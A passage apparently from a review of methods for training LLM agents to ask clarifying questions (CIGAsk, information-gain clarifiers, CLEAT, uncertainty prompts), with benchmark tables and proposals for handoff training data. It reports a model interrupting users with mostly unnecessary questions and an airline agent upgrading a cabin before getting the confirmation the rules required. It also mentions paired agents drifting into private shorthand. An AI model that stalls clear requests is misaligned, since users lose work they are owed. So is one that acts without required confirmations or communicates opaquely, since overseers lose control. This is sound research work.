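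Only 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, the 26% rate on clear questions means the model asked for clarification on roughly 430 clear questions and 270 ambiguous ones, so most of its interruptions were unnecessary. The same training made Gemma 2 9B more selective, and it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones.

Freezing the copy that scores the replies also mattered. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell to 0.607. Its estimates of what counted as useful changed with every update, so its training target was inconsistent.

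### Information gain and task results

Deng and colleagues' information-gain method, published in June 2026, uses a similar comparison but measures how likely the user's whole goal becomes after the exchange. A separate clarifier, built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, checks the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to ask a question.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent earned a reward of 0.65 for asking which payment method to use, because the answer revealed a gift card number that was part of the goal. A reward of 0.65 means that each word fragment of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking the customer to confirm what they had already said earned −0.05.

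The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks from tau-bench and tested it with five agent models. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The gain was larger on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on new retail tasks (1.4 points), although the clarifier had not been trained on airline tasks. This result is encouraging, but the airline test has only 50 tasks, so a 5.4-point gain means fewer than three extra successes per model.

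Missing information also explained few of Qwen3-8B's failures. The agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and no clarifier, and in only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start. Training it to ask perfect questions would therefore not have fixed most of its failures.

CLEAT, published in October 2026, rewards a question by its effect on the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, run the same task several times from the same point, with the same user goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The value of the question is

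*g* = *Q* − *V*

where *Q* is the average result after asking and *V* is the average result without the added question. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs after asking about Alex's team and in 50% otherwise, the question is worth 0.3. If it would have succeeded in 80% anyway, the question is worth nothing.

A separate model, the controller, learns to predict *g* and asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The agent learns from the same runs. Since training changes what the agent can do without help, the researchers kept updating the controller as the agent improved. When they stopped updating it early, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

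An answer can give an agent a lot of information without helping it with its task. In an example adapted from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, an agent must predict a coin toss and can ask about either the coin or an unrelated number from 1 to 8. Asking about the number gives it 3 bits of information and asking about the coin gives it 1, but only asking about the coin improves its prediction.

An answer also doesn't help an agent that ignores it. CLEAT detects this because it measures what the agent achieves, whereas a reward based on information gain would still credit the agent for asking.

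Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared CLEAT with their own implementation of the information-gain reward, using Qwen3-4B for both. These are five of the ten test settings:

| Test | No training | Information gain | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 43.8% | 63.7% |
| Airline service | 23.8% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Retail service | 20.9% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom service | 20.0% | 22.1% | 24.9% |
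| Judging whether instructions are complete | 65.7% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, though some of its leads over the next-best method were within the variation between runs. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because CLEAT also has a controller and a fixed procedure for listing possible questions.

A narrower experiment isolates the difference better because it changed only how CLEAT chose which questions to try during training, using information gain instead of predicted value. Predicted value did better in all six settings. On airline and telecom tasks, information gain did worse than no guidance.

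CLEAT's measurements take much more work. It needs at least four continuations from each point where it evaluates a question, and each must start from exactly the same state. That is feasible in a simulation but not after a real email has gone out. The information-gain method can score a question without finishing the task, but it needs a written statement of the user's goal.

### Getting agents to ask without training

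Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, did not train a new model but divided the work between agents, with one looking for missing information and another writing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement resolved 69.4% of software issues that had details removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The improvement is larger than AgentAsk's, but the tasks, models and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison.

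A separate detector has an advantage in handoffs because it can concentrate on whether the brief is complete without also having to finish the job. However, *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a later method for choosing clarifying questions, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions. The *CONTRA* method scored higher with four coding agents, each limited to five questions per task.

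Another option is to have an agent report two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts agents to rate their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. A subagent could be 90% confident that sending an email is the right step and still report high uncertainty about the request because "Alex" could be more than one person. The agent has to ask for clarification if request uncertainty is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for the individual values a tool needs, such as an email's recipient.

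Matsnev tested the prompt on five models, with details missing from half the tasks. On household tasks, the average F1 score for deciding when to ask was 73% higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. But results varied greatly between models. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on 11%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 on household tasks made DeepSeek-v3.2-exp better at deciding when to ask but almost stopped GPT-5.1 from asking, so developers would need to choose a threshold for each model.

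The extra ratings may also have distracted the agents slightly. Across all tests, average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence rating and 27.0% with the two separate ratings.

### Whether the gains carry over

There is some evidence that learned asking works in new domains. Deng and colleagues' clarifier helped with airline tasks after training on retail tasks, and CLEAT had the best average in two environments that Huang, Zhang and colleagues had left out of training. AgentAsk worked in systems it hadn't trained on, but the benchmarks were the same in each system. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk for each new set of ambiguous questions, so their results show that the training method carries over but not whether a single trained model would.

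None of these experiments tested tools that hide a second candidate. The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved also applies to trained agents. Training could make a subagent more cautious about an address book that often omits people, but it couldn't teach the subagent to ask only when the address book has left out a second Alex. Teaching the subagent to run a more complete search would be more useful, if the tool allows one.

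Wrong answers to an agent's questions are a serious problem during training as well as afterwards. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller models as the simulated user. In a check of eight cases, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched what the user meant in all eight, but Qwen2.5-3B's matched in only one. For example, when the agent asked which period the user meant, the 3B model answered "Fiscal Year 2019" instead of the first to second quarter.

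| Simulated user in training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46.2% |

With the unreliable user, the agent learned to ask about half as often. That is sensible if answers are usually wrong, but the agent would then ask a reliable sender too little. An agent trained only with reliable answers would ask an unreliable sender too much, because it has never had a reason to doubt a reply.

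AgentAsk has an advantage here because working agents answer its questions and can make mistakes. But Lin and colleagues don't report how often those answers were wrong, and a wrong answer can still receive the full effectiveness reward.

The timing of questions may not carry over well to handoffs either. Deng and colleagues' clarifier runs only after a tool call. In one airline task, the agent upgraded a passenger's cabin before the clarifier asked whether the $600 budget applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The cost was within budget, but the agent had already acted without the confirmation the airline's rules required. In a handoff, the check has to run before any tool call that depends on the unsettled term.

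### What training data for handoffs would need

Each training example should contain the sender's full history, the brief it wrote and everything the receiver can read. It should also record what the sender meant by each important term. Without that record, training can reward the receiver for sending an email even if it went to the wrong person named Alex.

Training examples should come in groups that differ in one respect. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark with 69 families of tasks about running software systems. The benchmark varies how clearly an instruction identifies its target while keeping the system and the correct safe action the same. It also counts acting on the wrong target separately from doing more than the instruction allowed. Training data for handoffs could similarly pair "send it to Alex" with "send it to Alex in legal",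 so that the receiving agent learns to ask only about the first.

The sender should not always be available or right. A simulated sender that works from a real history, instead of an answer key, would produce more realistic mistakes. The receiver needs to learn a different response to each kind of sender:

| Sender's response | What the receiver should learn to do |
|---|---|
| Quotes the manager's instruction | Act on the answer |
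| Says it doesn't know | Take the question to a person, or hand the task back |
| Names someone but can't say why | Check the answer before doing anything irreversible |
| Doesn't reply | Do the parts that don't depend on the answer, then hand back the rest |

The reward also has to penalise a wrong email more than an unfinished task. Otherwise, the receiver loses nothing by guessing when the sender doesn't reply.

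The same data could train senders. An orchestrator could get a higher reward when its subagent picks the right person without having to ask, which would encourage it to write "Alex Moreno, in legal" from the start. Developers should train each orchestrator with several different subagents, since two agents that only work together might settle on shorthand that no other agent would understand.
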